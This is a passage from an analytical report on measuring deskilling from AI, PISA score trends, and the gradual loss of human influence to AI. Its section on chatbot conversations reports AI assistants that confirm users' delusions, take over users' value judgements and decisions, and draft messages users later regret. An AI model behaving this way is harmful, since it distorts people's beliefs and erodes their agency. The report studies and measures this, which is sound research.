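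### People who were still learning

Most of the other experiments concern learning, so they are more relevant to never-skilling than to deskilling.

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues that compared ordinary maths practice with two AI tools among nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One tool was a fairly unrestricted chatbot that could supply answers, and the other was a tutor that guided students with hints. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than in ordinary practice. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as those students. The higher practice scores therefore did not mean that students could do more on their own. The trial tested particular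 topics and an early generation of chatbots, and did not follow students for years.

*How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes a randomised trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All of them knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library they had to use to write two features. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The largest gap was on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. Those without AI had made more errors and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

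The sample was small, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 30 points for the gap. The engineers took the quiz within minutes of the task, so the trial cannot show whether the gap lasts. They had no Trio skills beforehand, so the gap is evidence of weaker learning rather than lost skill.

AI can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let students in a random half of the laboratory sessions use AI. These students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%, on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without help.

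Time is one likely reason for the difference. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and looking things up. In ordinary coursework, a student who finishes early can stop studying. How people use AI probably matters too. Most of the students with AI asked it for explanations or feedback. Those who had it write for them submitted better essays at first but had no advantage a week later, although there were fewer than ten of them. In Anthropic's trial, engineers who handed the coding or debugging to AI averaged under 40% on the quiz, while those who asked conceptual questions or requested explanations averaged at least 65%. But people chose how to use AI, and more curious people might have learned more anyway.

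### Less effort when the tool disappears

Poor unassisted performance may also mean that people stopped trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* by letting people skip questions. In the first of three online experiments, 354 people worked on fraction problems. A randomly assigned group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 for 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had worked without AI throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

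This experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who failed to solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test without knowing fractions. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost far more of its weakest members. In a second experiment with 667 people, Liu and colleagues screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was larger again, with the AI group scoring 76% and the control group 89%, and the AI group skipped more.

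The AI group had less practice during the session, and some of them seem to have given up more easily once they were used to instant answers. Participants also received the same pay however well they did, so they had little reason to persist. These are more likely explanations for the result than lost skill, since adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

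In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked AI for answers did worst on the final problems, solving 65%. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had access to AI but did not use it solved 89%. The last group did better than the control group, who also worked without AI, which suggests that people who turn down help are unusual. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if everyone turned it down.

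### Workers who kept what they had learned

Some workers who have used AI for a period perform better without it than they did before. Tsipursky describes research on 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among newer and less skilled agents. During outages, agents who had used the assistant kept some of the improvement. These outages were an unplanned test of withdrawing the assistant, but they were not randomised, and the agents all worked for one firm.

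Contractor and Reyes also mention a drafting assistant that improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Their other example is *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an online experiment lasting about 20 minutes in which adults with less education kept some of their gains on a follow-up task.

A possible explanation is that the support agents could see a good reply, send it and find out how the customer reacted, while a student who copies a solution gets no such feedback. Tsipursky calls this a hypothesis, because nobody has tested it by randomly varying the feedback. It also doesn't explain why the junior lawyers failed to improve. They may have known too little to recognise what was good about the drafts.

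The experiments are much stronger evidence that AI can weaken learning than that it destroys existing skill. Of these studies, only the Polish one points to deskilling among experts, and a lapse in attention could explain its result. None of the studies shows a lasting loss across a population. Fan makes the same point about learning and argues that existing data cannot settle the question. Part of the reason is that researchers have neglected the subject. *Brainrot* searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling.

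### How many cases a monitor needs

Hospitals could run a withdrawal test routinely, using examinations they already perform. The number they need in each period to detect a change from one rate, p₁, to another, p₂, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change, known as 80% power. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, this gives

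n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.06² ≈ 820.

Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from before AI was introduced with 648 from afterwards. A study of that size would miss a fall this large about one time in four.

The table shows how the number changes with the question. The last row assumes, for illustration, that 5 in every 1,000 patients develop bowel cancer in the ten years after a colonoscopy and that a loss of skill raises this to 6.

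| Change to detect | Power | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4% | 80% | 820 |
| Detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4% | 90% | 1,100 |
| Detection rate falls from 28.4% to 25.4% | 80% | 3,400 |
| Cancers rise from 5 to 6 per 1,000 patients | 80% | 86,000 |

The four Polish centres together performed almost enough examinations in three months to detect the 6-point fall. A single centre, with about 200 examinations a quarter, would need a year for each period, and one doctor, with about 42, would need nearly five years. Hospitals can therefore use this test to monitor groups of doctors but not individuals. The formula also assumes that examinations are independent. If some doctors get much worse while others improve, the average becomes less certain, and the only way to reduce that uncertainty is to include more doctors.

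Cancer rates would take too long to measure. At their pace in autumn 2021, the four centres would need about 27 years to examine 86,000 patients, and then another ten years to see who developed cancer. Doctors found 6 cancers during examinations in the first period and 8 in the second, which is too few to compare.

Detection rates are available much sooner than cancer outcomes, but they are still a proxy. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. High detection predicts fewer cancers, but this isn't enough to satisfy Prentice's condition. In the Polish study, doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas per 100 examinations both before and after AI was introduced, so the adenomas they missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones.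 But the study included fewer than 100 advanced adenomas in total, so it could easily have missed a substantial change.

### Running the test in practice

An employer cannot test every task. The best tasks to test are those that people would have to take over if the tool failed, and those they need to understand to check its work. Anthropic's results on debugging, like the research on pilots, suggest testing whether people can diagnose a fault.

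Employers could test whether people trust an AI tool too much by leaving it on and planting errors in its output, because a withdrawal test will not show this. Tsipursky describes an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers attempted realistic consulting tasks. On one problem, which researchers chose because the AI would get it wrong, people with AI were 19% less likely to answer correctly than people without it.

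How often to test depends on the detection time and the cost. Where the work produces its own data, the simplest method is to switch the tool off on randomly chosen days, much as the Polish centres did. A centre with 200 examinations a quarter that turned AI off on one day in five would collect only about 40 unassisted examinations. Twenty such centres would collect 800, almost enough to detect a 6-point fall from one quarter to the next. Days without AI also give doctors practice, which is good for their skills but makes the results a poor guide to skills at centres that never turn the tool off.

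A scheduled test gives people time to revise and concentrate, so it measures roughly the best they can do. A surprise test is closer to a real breakdown and includes any loss of attention or effort. Using both would help to separate a lack of skill from a loss of attention or effort. If a group does well in scheduled tests and badly in surprise ones, managers should look at motivation and workload before they pay for retraining. Real outages can serve as free surprise tests if someone records how people perform. They are not random, though, and if a system tends to fail when demand is high, poor results may mean that everyone was busy.

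Turning off a helpful tool can harm patients. If AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, as in the pooled trials, using it on the 820 patients examined without it would have found at least one adenoma in about 66 more of them. The Polish trial did not require patients' consent, partly because AI was a routinely approved, minimally invasive device. The case for switching it off is reasonable while its effect on cancer remains unproven. Zhou reports that American gastroenterology guidelines in 2025 made no recommendation for or against such tools for that reason. If AI turns out to prevent cancers, withholding it will be much harder to justify.

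Safer methods can provide similar information. A doctor could inspect each section of the bowel unaided and then look again with the AI on, so that the patient still benefits from it. This takes longer, and a doctor who knows a second look is coming may be less careful the first time. Doctors could also mark growths in recorded videos, which poses no risk to patients and lets everyone work on the same cases. But this doesn't test how well they handle the instrument, and they may concentrate harder in an exam than at the end of a long shift.

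Researchers can compare people who learned with AI from the start with people who trained without it, ideally in a randomised trial. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison without randomisation and found that doctors trained with AI later performed better on quality measures. This suggests that training with AI does not necessarily produce weaker doctors, but the study included only six of them.

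Where everyone has trained with AI, examiners can still give newcomers the tests that earlier generations took, or check whether they meet a fixed standard for working without AI. They could also teach a sample of newcomers without AI and record how long they take to reach that standard. Two groups might both fail at first, but if one needs three weeks of teaching and the other needs two years, the second would be much worse off if the AI failed. Repeating this with new samples every few years would show whether the skill was becoming harder to recover.

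## Reading population skill surveys and finding causes

A withdrawal test usually covers one hospital, firm or classroom. To see whether a skill is declining across a country, researchers need a population survey, which tests a representative sample of people at regular intervals. The best-known example is PISA, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has run since 2000. The OECD published the results of the 2025 round on 8 September 2026. Students took those tests after chatbots had become popular, whereas the previous round ended just before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

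### How PISA samples students and compares scores

More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 PISA test. Cormann (2026) likens the method to an opinion poll in *International launch of PISA 2025*, because the OECD tests only a carefully chosen sample in each country, and together the samples represent about 33 million 15-year-olds. Schleicher (2026), the OECD's education director, notes in *PISA 2025* that students do not revise for the test and that it does not affect their grades. Schools therefore have little reason to teach to it, but students also have little reason to try hard. Because students answer without a chatbot, PISA measures unassisted performance across whole populations.

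The OECD reuses some questions from earlier rounds, and keeps them secret in between, so that scores stay comparable. Statisticians estimate how hard each question is and use the repeated ones to place new results on the old scale. Easier new questions should therefore not raise scores, although the choice of repeated questions adds some uncertainty to every trend.

Readers also have to check which countries an average includes. The average reading score in 2025 was 461 for OECD countries as a whole and 463 for the 35 whose results can be compared with 2022. Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026) gives 466, down from 501 in 2012, probably for a smaller group with longer records. These three averages are all for 2025, so the differences between them are not changes over time.

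PISA also misses 15-year-olds who are not in school. The OECD estimates that 20% of students are low performers in all three subjects, but Schleicher's figure, which includes teenagers outside PISA's coverage, is 29%. If a country brings more poor teenagers into school, its average can fall even though nobody has learned less. The OECD's *Fifteen-year-old students in Costa Rica and the context in which they learn* suggests that this explains an apparent decline in Costa Rica. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* says that it does not explain the decline across the OECD.

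### The decline in scores

Across the OECD, average reading scores fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and mathematics scores by 22. Science scores fell by only 7 and did not change significantly after 2022. Reading had been declining since about 2012, whereas mathematics held steady until 2018 and then dropped sharply.

The OECD equates 20 points with roughly a year of learning at age 15, which would make the fall in reading almost a year and a half of learning. This conversion is crude, since estimates for individual countries range from about 10 points a year in Serbia to 25 in the United Kingdom, and the OECD warns against applying a single figure everywhere.

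### Hasty reading

A score shows how many questions students got right, but not how they went about answering. Because students take PISA on computers, the OECD can also record how long each answer took and count hasty answers, meaning those that are both fast and wrong. A student who gets a question wrong in five seconds probably didn't read it properly, while one who gets it wrong after two minutes probably tried and failed.

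Published figures for hasty reading differ, and they seem to count different things. The OECD's summary reports that it nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%, while NDTV reports a rise from 6.6% to 11.4%. Both describe OECD countries (35 of them, in NDTV's case), so the choice of countries probably doesn't explain the difference. The 9% seems to be a share of responses, since Politis' *PISA 2025 Report Highlights Persistent Education Challenges in Cyprus* gives an OECD average of 8.9% of responses in the reading test, against 24.9% in Cyprus. The 11.4% matches the OECD's figure for the share of students who were hasty on the fluency items, a set of simple sentences at the start of the test. The difference is harder to spot because the OECD's *Executive summary* says that the share of hasty students almost doubled.

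In principle, students could start reading more hastily before their scores fall, which would make hasty reading a leading indicator. PISA data do not establish this order, because hasty reading and scores both worsened over the same rounds.

Hasty answers are also hard to interpret. Students left fewer questions unreached in 2025 than in 2018, so some may have guessed where they would once have run out of time. They also reported making less effort. If they simply cared less about PISA, their reading might be as good as ever. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* describes several checks. Careless students often tick the same box throughout a questionnaire, even when the statements contradict each other, but this was slightly less common in 2025 than in 2018. Reading scores also tended to fall at least as much among students who took the reading test first, so tiredness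 is not a good explanation for the decline. These checks make general indifference less likely, but a student could fill in a questionnaire carefully and still rush through a long text.

### AI use and science scores

In the 2025 round, the OECD asked students how often they used chatbots for schoolwork. Across member countries, 46% of students used them at least weekly to help them learn. Only 14% never or almost never used them for any of the purposes in the questionnaire, according to *Student school life and beyond*.

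The link between AI use and science scores depends on what students use AI for. Students who used it to summarise texts, research a new topic or draft assignments scored about 20 points lower than those who did not. Students who used it weekly for the more general purpose "to help me learn" scored about the same as non-users. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) says that these weekly users outperformed everyone else, but the OECD describes them as similar to non-users after allowing for social background.

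The 20-point gap comes from comparing different students at one moment. Schleicher acknowledges that AI may not have caused the gap, because struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI. PISA tests each student only once, so analysts can't check whether the AI users were behind before they started using it.

The size of the gap is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. Suppose half of all students use AI for such tasks and this lowers each one's score by 20 points. The average science score should then have fallen by 10 points since 2022, when almost nobody had a chatbot. It fell by 3 points, which could be chance. AI could still have caused the whole gap, but only if something else raised science scores by about 7 points at the same time.

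Scores also don't fall steadily as students use AI more often. Peoples Gazette (2026) reports average scores of 509 for students who never use AI for tasks like these and 481 for daily users. But students who used AI to summarise or research only once or twice a year scored lower than those who used it between once a month and twice a week. Such rare use can hardly harm a student's science learning, so the occasional users must differ from the others in some other way.

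Social background does not explain why non-users score higher. They tend to come from poorer families, which should lower their scores, so background probably narrows the gap. Study habits are a more likely explanation, since students who don't use AI for specific tasks are also more likely to say they seek help when they need it. The link between AI use and scores also changes direction between countries. Regular use of AI for drafting is associated with scores 36 points lower in New Zealand and 29 lower in Canada, but 24 higher in Thailand and 21 higher in Macao.

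### Other causes of the decline

The fall in reading began about a decade before chatbots, so they can't be its only cause, though they could have contributed later. K-12 Dive quotes Schleicher using the same kind of argument to dismiss the pandemic as a compelling explanation, but the pandemic could also have contributed later.

Evidence from younger children is more informative. The international survey PIRLS tested the reading of children aged about 9 or 10 in 2016 and 2021. Schleicher reports that falls in PIRLS scores foreshadowed most of the later falls in PISA reading scores. Much of the problem therefore seems to start in primary school, and these children took PIRLS before ChatGPT was released.

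The pandemic's effect is hard to isolate because the length of school closures does not predict the decline. In the first months of the pandemic, Sweden kept its schools open, while Costa Rica and Colombia closed theirs for about 20 weeks. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 21 points in Sweden and 9 in Colombia, and did not change significantly in Costa Rica. The pandemic may have lowered scores through habits that outlasted it, such as missing school. Across OECD countries, the share of fourth-grade students who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

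Phones and social media overlap with AI even more closely. The share of students who spend over an hour a day on social networks rose by almost six percentage points between 2022 and 2025, although their total leisure time on devices outside school fell. A response to a problem can also easily be mistaken for its cause. In 2025, countries where more schools banned phones tended to have lower science scores. The OECD suggests that weaker school systems may have been more likely to introduce bans, and it found no link between the spread of bans since 2022 and changes in science or reading scores.

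Comparing trends across countries is better than comparing levels, but it produces too many possible causes. Reading scores fell more where students became less curious (a correlation of 0.54) and where a growing share said that other students had threatened them (0.63 in absolute value). Few people would conclude that bullying caused most of the decline. The OECD favours a combination of many small causes.

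### The adult skills survey

The OECD also runs a Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65. The latest round took place in 2022 and 2023 and covered about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies. Since the first round, about a decade earlier, average literacy had improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark and had stagnated or fallen elsewhere. Average numeracy had improved in eight countries.

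Chatbots can't have caused those results, because few adults had used one for more than a few months. The decline suggests that something broader than schools or AI was already lowering skills, though ageing and migration also changed who was in the sample. For research on AI, the survey is most useful as a baseline. Its rounds are a decade apart, so it would be slow to reveal a new decline.

The OECD's *Do countries face different low skill challenges* sorts adults into fluent, effortful, surface and struggling readers. Surface readers seem to be the closest adult equivalent of hasty students. Among native-born adults, struggling readers are ten percentage points more likely than fluent ones to be outside the labour force. But migrants make up 38% of struggling readers, and many of them are probably reading in a language they are still learning. A rise in struggling readers would therefore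 be poor evidence of deskilling.

### Designs that can separate causes

Sawchuk (2026) points out in *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* that PISA was not designed to identify causes. Researchers can still learn about causes without a permanent control group if people's exposure to AI differs in timing, amount or kind.

One way to find causes is to compare regions that introduce an AI tool in different years. The tool's effect should begin at a different time in each, whereas a national shock such as a pandemic hits them all at once. The order of adoption should ideally be random, because keen or desperate schools may otherwise go first. A ministry that can't supply every school at once could easily draw lots to set the order. Schleicher complains that education systems adopt new technology with far less testing than new vaccines get.

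When researchers estimate how an AI tool affects skills, only regions that have not yet adopted the tool are a fair comparison, and eventually there will be none left. Suppose a tool lowers scores by 2 points for every year of use, and that region A adopts it at the start of 2026 and region B at the start of 2028. Between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, region A falls from −4 to −8 and region B falls from 0 to −4. Both have lost 4 points, so an analyst who uses A as the control group for B will conclude that the tool is harmless.

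Bans let researchers study what happens when students use AI less. Sawchuk reports that New York City and Los Angeles have frozen or severely limited AI use in classrooms, so researchers can compare their students' progress with that in similar cities. They should check that the cities were following similar trends beforehand, given the misleading pattern with phone bans. Because students can still use chatbots at home, a ban might cut their total use by only a fifth, and a true effect of 10 points would then appear as a difference of about 2. Detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many students, so a study that finds no effect would be weak evidence that there is none.

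Outages can serve as surprise tests of how well people perform without a tool, but they are usually too short for people to rebuild a skill or lose one. An outage lasting a school term would show more about recovery, but it would be undesirable.

A dose-response study compares people with different amounts of exposure. PISA's version is weak because it relies on students' memories and has no earlier scores for the same students. A better study would take records of AI use from the software and follow the same students for several years. If AI causes the harm, the students whose use grows most should have the largest drops from their own past scores, and their use should increase before their scores drop. If their scores drop first, they may have turned to AI because they were struggling.

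Researchers can also compare cohorts born in different years. The table shows how old the students in four PISA rounds were when schools closed in 2020 and when ChatGPT appeared. The dates of future rounds assume that the OECD keeps to its new four-year cycle.

| PISA round | Approximate year of birth | Age when schools closed | Age when ChatGPT appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2006 | 13 or 14 | 16 |
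| 2025 | 2009 | 10 or 11 | 13 |
| 2029 | 2013 | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| 2033 | 2017 | 2 or 3 | 5 |

If lost schooling during the pandemic is the main cause, scores should largely recover by 2033, because the students tested then had not yet started school when schools closed. If AI is the main cause, scores should keep falling as students spend more of their education with it. Lasting changes in school attendance could make these explanations harder to tell apart, and the comparison would not separate the effects of AI from those of phones, which all these cohorts have grown up with. Waiting until 2033 is risky, but countries with yearly exams at age 11 could make a similar comparison several years sooner.

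The remaining design uses a negative control, an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect but its rivals should. A chatbot can summarise a chapter for a student, but 15-year-olds rarely need one to read a simple sentence. Suppose that summarising scores fall by 10 points in schools with heavy AI use and by 5 in schools with light use, while scores for reading simple sentences fall by 6 and 4. The estimated effect of AI is

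[(−10) − (−5)] − [(−6) − (−4)] = −3 points.

The second bracket removes influences such as phones and absence if they affect both skills equally. But students who read fewer long texts may eventually read simple sentences more slowly too, which would make the estimate too small.

### A fingerprint for AI-related skill loss

Researchers can combine these designs by specifying, before the next set of data arrives, the pattern each cause would produce. There are no equations to supply these patterns, so the predictions below are rough and rest on judgement.

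| | AI | Pandemic | Phones and social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the loss begins | After 2022, then grows with years of use | 2020, then fades in younger cohorts | Gradually, from the early 2010s |
| Which skills suffer most | Those people delegate, such as summarising and drafting | Those schools were teaching during the closures | Those that need long attention |
| Who loses most | Heavy users, especially those who started young | Students who missed the most teaching | Students who are most distracted |
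| Work done with AI | Stays good or improves | Suffers along with unassisted work | Suffers somewhat |

The last row may be the most distinctive. In the Turkish school trial, students with a chatbot did better in practice sessions but worse in the exam, whereas absence from school should lower both results. PISA cannot show this contrast because it tests students only without AI, but schools could look for it by comparing homework marks with exam results.

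The timing of the PISA decline is mixed evidence about its causes. The figures below are averages for OECD countries, and the fall in reading scores between 2018 and 2022 is the difference between two published changes.

| | Change 2018–2022 | Points per year | Change 2022–2025 | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −11 | −2.8 | −14 | −4.7 |
| Mathematics | −15 | −3.8 | −9 | −3.0 |

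Reading scores fell faster after chatbots arrived. At the earlier rate, they would have fallen by about 8 points between 2022 and 2025. They fell by about 14, which leaves about 6 points that AI or something else new could explain. Mathematics scores fell by about 9 points, 2 fewer than the 11 expected at their earlier rate. If AI caused the extra loss in reading, it is unclear why mathematics, which chatbots can also do, shows no extra loss. Two intervals are also too few to establish that either trend has changed.

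The types of reading that declined do not closely match the pattern expected from AI. Between 2018 and 2022, students declined most on tasks that required them to evaluate a text or combine information from several places, and least on finding a single fact. This happened before students had AI summaries, though it is roughly the pattern those summaries might cause. Over the whole period from 2018 to 2025, the decline was more even across types of task, although AI should have made it more uneven. The share of students who quickly and accurately read simple sentences, which would serve as a negative control, also fell by about seven percentage points over that period. PISA's core tests do not measure drafting, one of the tasks that students hand to chatbots.

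The AI explanation best fits the data on which students lost most. Frequent AI users tend to come from more advantaged families, and between 2022 and 2025 reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged students but by only 4 among disadvantaged ones. The gap was 88 points in 2018 and 77 in 2025, which implies that it widened slightly before 2022 and then narrowed quickly. Neither the pandemic nor phones would obviously explain a reversal at that time. But advantaged students' scores may also have fallen more because they gave up more reading for pleasure, having done more of it before. To test the AI explanation properly, researchers would need to know whether the advantaged students who used AI most also lost the most.

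The comparison between countries, however, shows the opposite of what a large harm from AI should produce. Schleicher lists ten places where more than 40% of students use AI to draft assignments at least weekly. Nine of them have comparable reading scores for 2022 and 2025. Scores rose in five (the Philippines, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Saudi Arabia), and none of the nine fell by as much as the OECD average of 14 points. In Japan and Estonia, where students use AI less, reading scores fell by 13 and 12 points. Several of the places with heavy AI use started from low scores and may have been catching up for other reasons, so this does not show that AI helped.

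On this evidence, AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in PISA scores, though it may have contributed to the fall in reading since 2022. The students had used chatbots for at most about two and a half years, so any slow loss of skill would barely have begun. The OECD could make the 2029 round much more informative by adding a writing task, giving some randomly chosen students an AI tool for part of the test, and linking results to students' earlier exam scores where countries allow it.

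## Measuring dependence on AI and loss of human influence

People can keep a skill but stop using it to make decisions. A loan officer who can assess applications may still approve whatever the software recommends, and testing the officer without the software would not reveal this. Gradual disempowerment is a loss of influence as well as skill, so monitoring it also requires proxies for who makes the decisions. Researchers have looked for these proxies in chatbot conversations, national statistics and the mathematics of voting.

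### Signs of lost influence in chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two researchers had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

People are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose someone who wants to protect a local forest is short of time and asks an AI to write to the council. They are disempowered if the letter misstates their view, even though they could have written a good letter themselves, but not if it expresses their view accurately.

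The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could disempower the user, even if it doesn't. They compare this with seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This gives the doctor power over the patient, but the patient is harmed only if the doctor acts against their interests.

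AI models did the classification. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

- Reality distortion potential is severe if, for example, the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
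- Value judgement distortion potential is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI.
- Action distortion potential is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

When a rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also checked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had drafted.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. An average across all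 subjects could therefore fall just because more programmers started using the chatbot.

Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a probable lower bound, because people may never realise they have adopted a false belief, and those who regret following the AI's advice may not come back to say so. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not check what users did next.

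But the classifier could also make errors that inflate the figures. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but it could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. False alarms matter most when what is being counted is rare. If the classifier rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would amount to 0.05% of conversations, about two-thirds of the figure for severe reality distortion.

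### Changes over time

Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose that summer but fell towards the end of the period.

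The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, so the releases are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shift towards personal subjects cannot fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those subjects. The people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot. Better models could also have caused an apparent rise, because if fewer people click thumbs-down over factual errors, personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback.

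Sampling noise is a minor problem for this proxy. Detecting a 20% rise in severe reality distortion potential would take about 570,000 conversations in each period by the formula used earlier for colonoscopies, far fewer than Anthropic analysed from a single week. Changing the rating model is a bigger problem. If a newer model replaces Opus 4.5, analysts will need to have both models rate the same conversations for a while. Sharma and colleagues expect results to differ substantially between AI companies, and they have published their classifier instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis.

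User satisfaction would be a poor substitute for measuring disempowerment directly, because it misses losses that people do not notice. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They also gave high ratings to conversations in which they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted on the AI's advice or accepted its value judgements, often with signs of regret.

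Conversation logs also cannot show the structural loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Someone's conversations with a chatbot could all be helpful and accurate even as employers and governments come to need people less.

### AI's share of the economy

Kulveit and colleagues propose society-wide metrics, including AI's share of economic output, the share of major decisions that AI makes, the share of widely consumed content that AI creates, and the complexity of the law. Of these, statisticians are closest to producing AI's share of economic output.

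In February, Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, noted that the US national accounts had no line for AI. In June the bureau's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year. The bureau already produces "satellite accounts", which use the same data as GDP to measure everything connected with one activity. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) report that, in these accounts, the marine economy was 1.8% of US GDP in 2022 and the digital economy was 10.0%. For AI, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives a preliminary estimate of about $250 billion in 2025, a little under 1% of US GDP.

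However, these figures measure the production of AI, such as building data centres and developing algorithms, whereas the worry about disempowerment is that AI will replace people in producing other things. A builder who pours concrete for a data centre counts as part of the AI economy, while a consultancy whose reports are all written by AI would still count mainly as a consultancy. According to Axios, Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI-related investment contributed about 0.73 percentage points to US growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, but this estimate covers spending on items such as power infrastructure and computing equipment, and doesn't show who makes decisions.

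Falling prices also make it harder to measure dependence on AI by spending. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI output, adjusted for quality, is growing by roughly 2,600% a year (a 27-fold increase). Its value in dollars grows far more slowly because each unit of AI work keeps getting cheaper. AI could therefore take over more and more of a society's work while accounting for a small share of its spending.

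Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index that would combine official surveys with AI companies' usage records to track adoption by industry and region. It would measure how much people use AI, not how much they spend on it. Like Keeling's carbon dioxide record, it would track the suspected cause of harm rather than the harm itself.

### AI's share of decisions, content and law

AI's share of major decisions is hard even to define. Suppose a bank's AI scores 10,000 loan applications, an employee signs off each result, and the board has set the score needed for approval. People made all 10,000 decisions if we go by who signed them, but the AI made nearly all of them if we go by what determined the results. One could also argue that the only major decision was the board's. Two banks that work the same way could therefore report 0% and nearly 100%, so any survey would need to set a definition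 first. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, says that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

Content is easier to count, at least in music. The French streaming service Deezer has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since early 2025. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*, Deezer received nearly 90,000 such tracks a day in June 2026, and they made up more than half of new uploads on peak days. But they accounted for 1 to 3% of streams, and Deezer says that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically to collect royalties. If 85% still applied, genuine listening to AI music would be less than 0.5% of all streams. AI's share of uploads is therefore much larger than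 its share of what people listen to. Kulveit and colleagues specify widely consumed content, so listening is the better match.

Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and had excluded more than 42 million by October 2026 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). A service that recommended them might have a much higher share, so Deezer's figure is not a forecast for other services.

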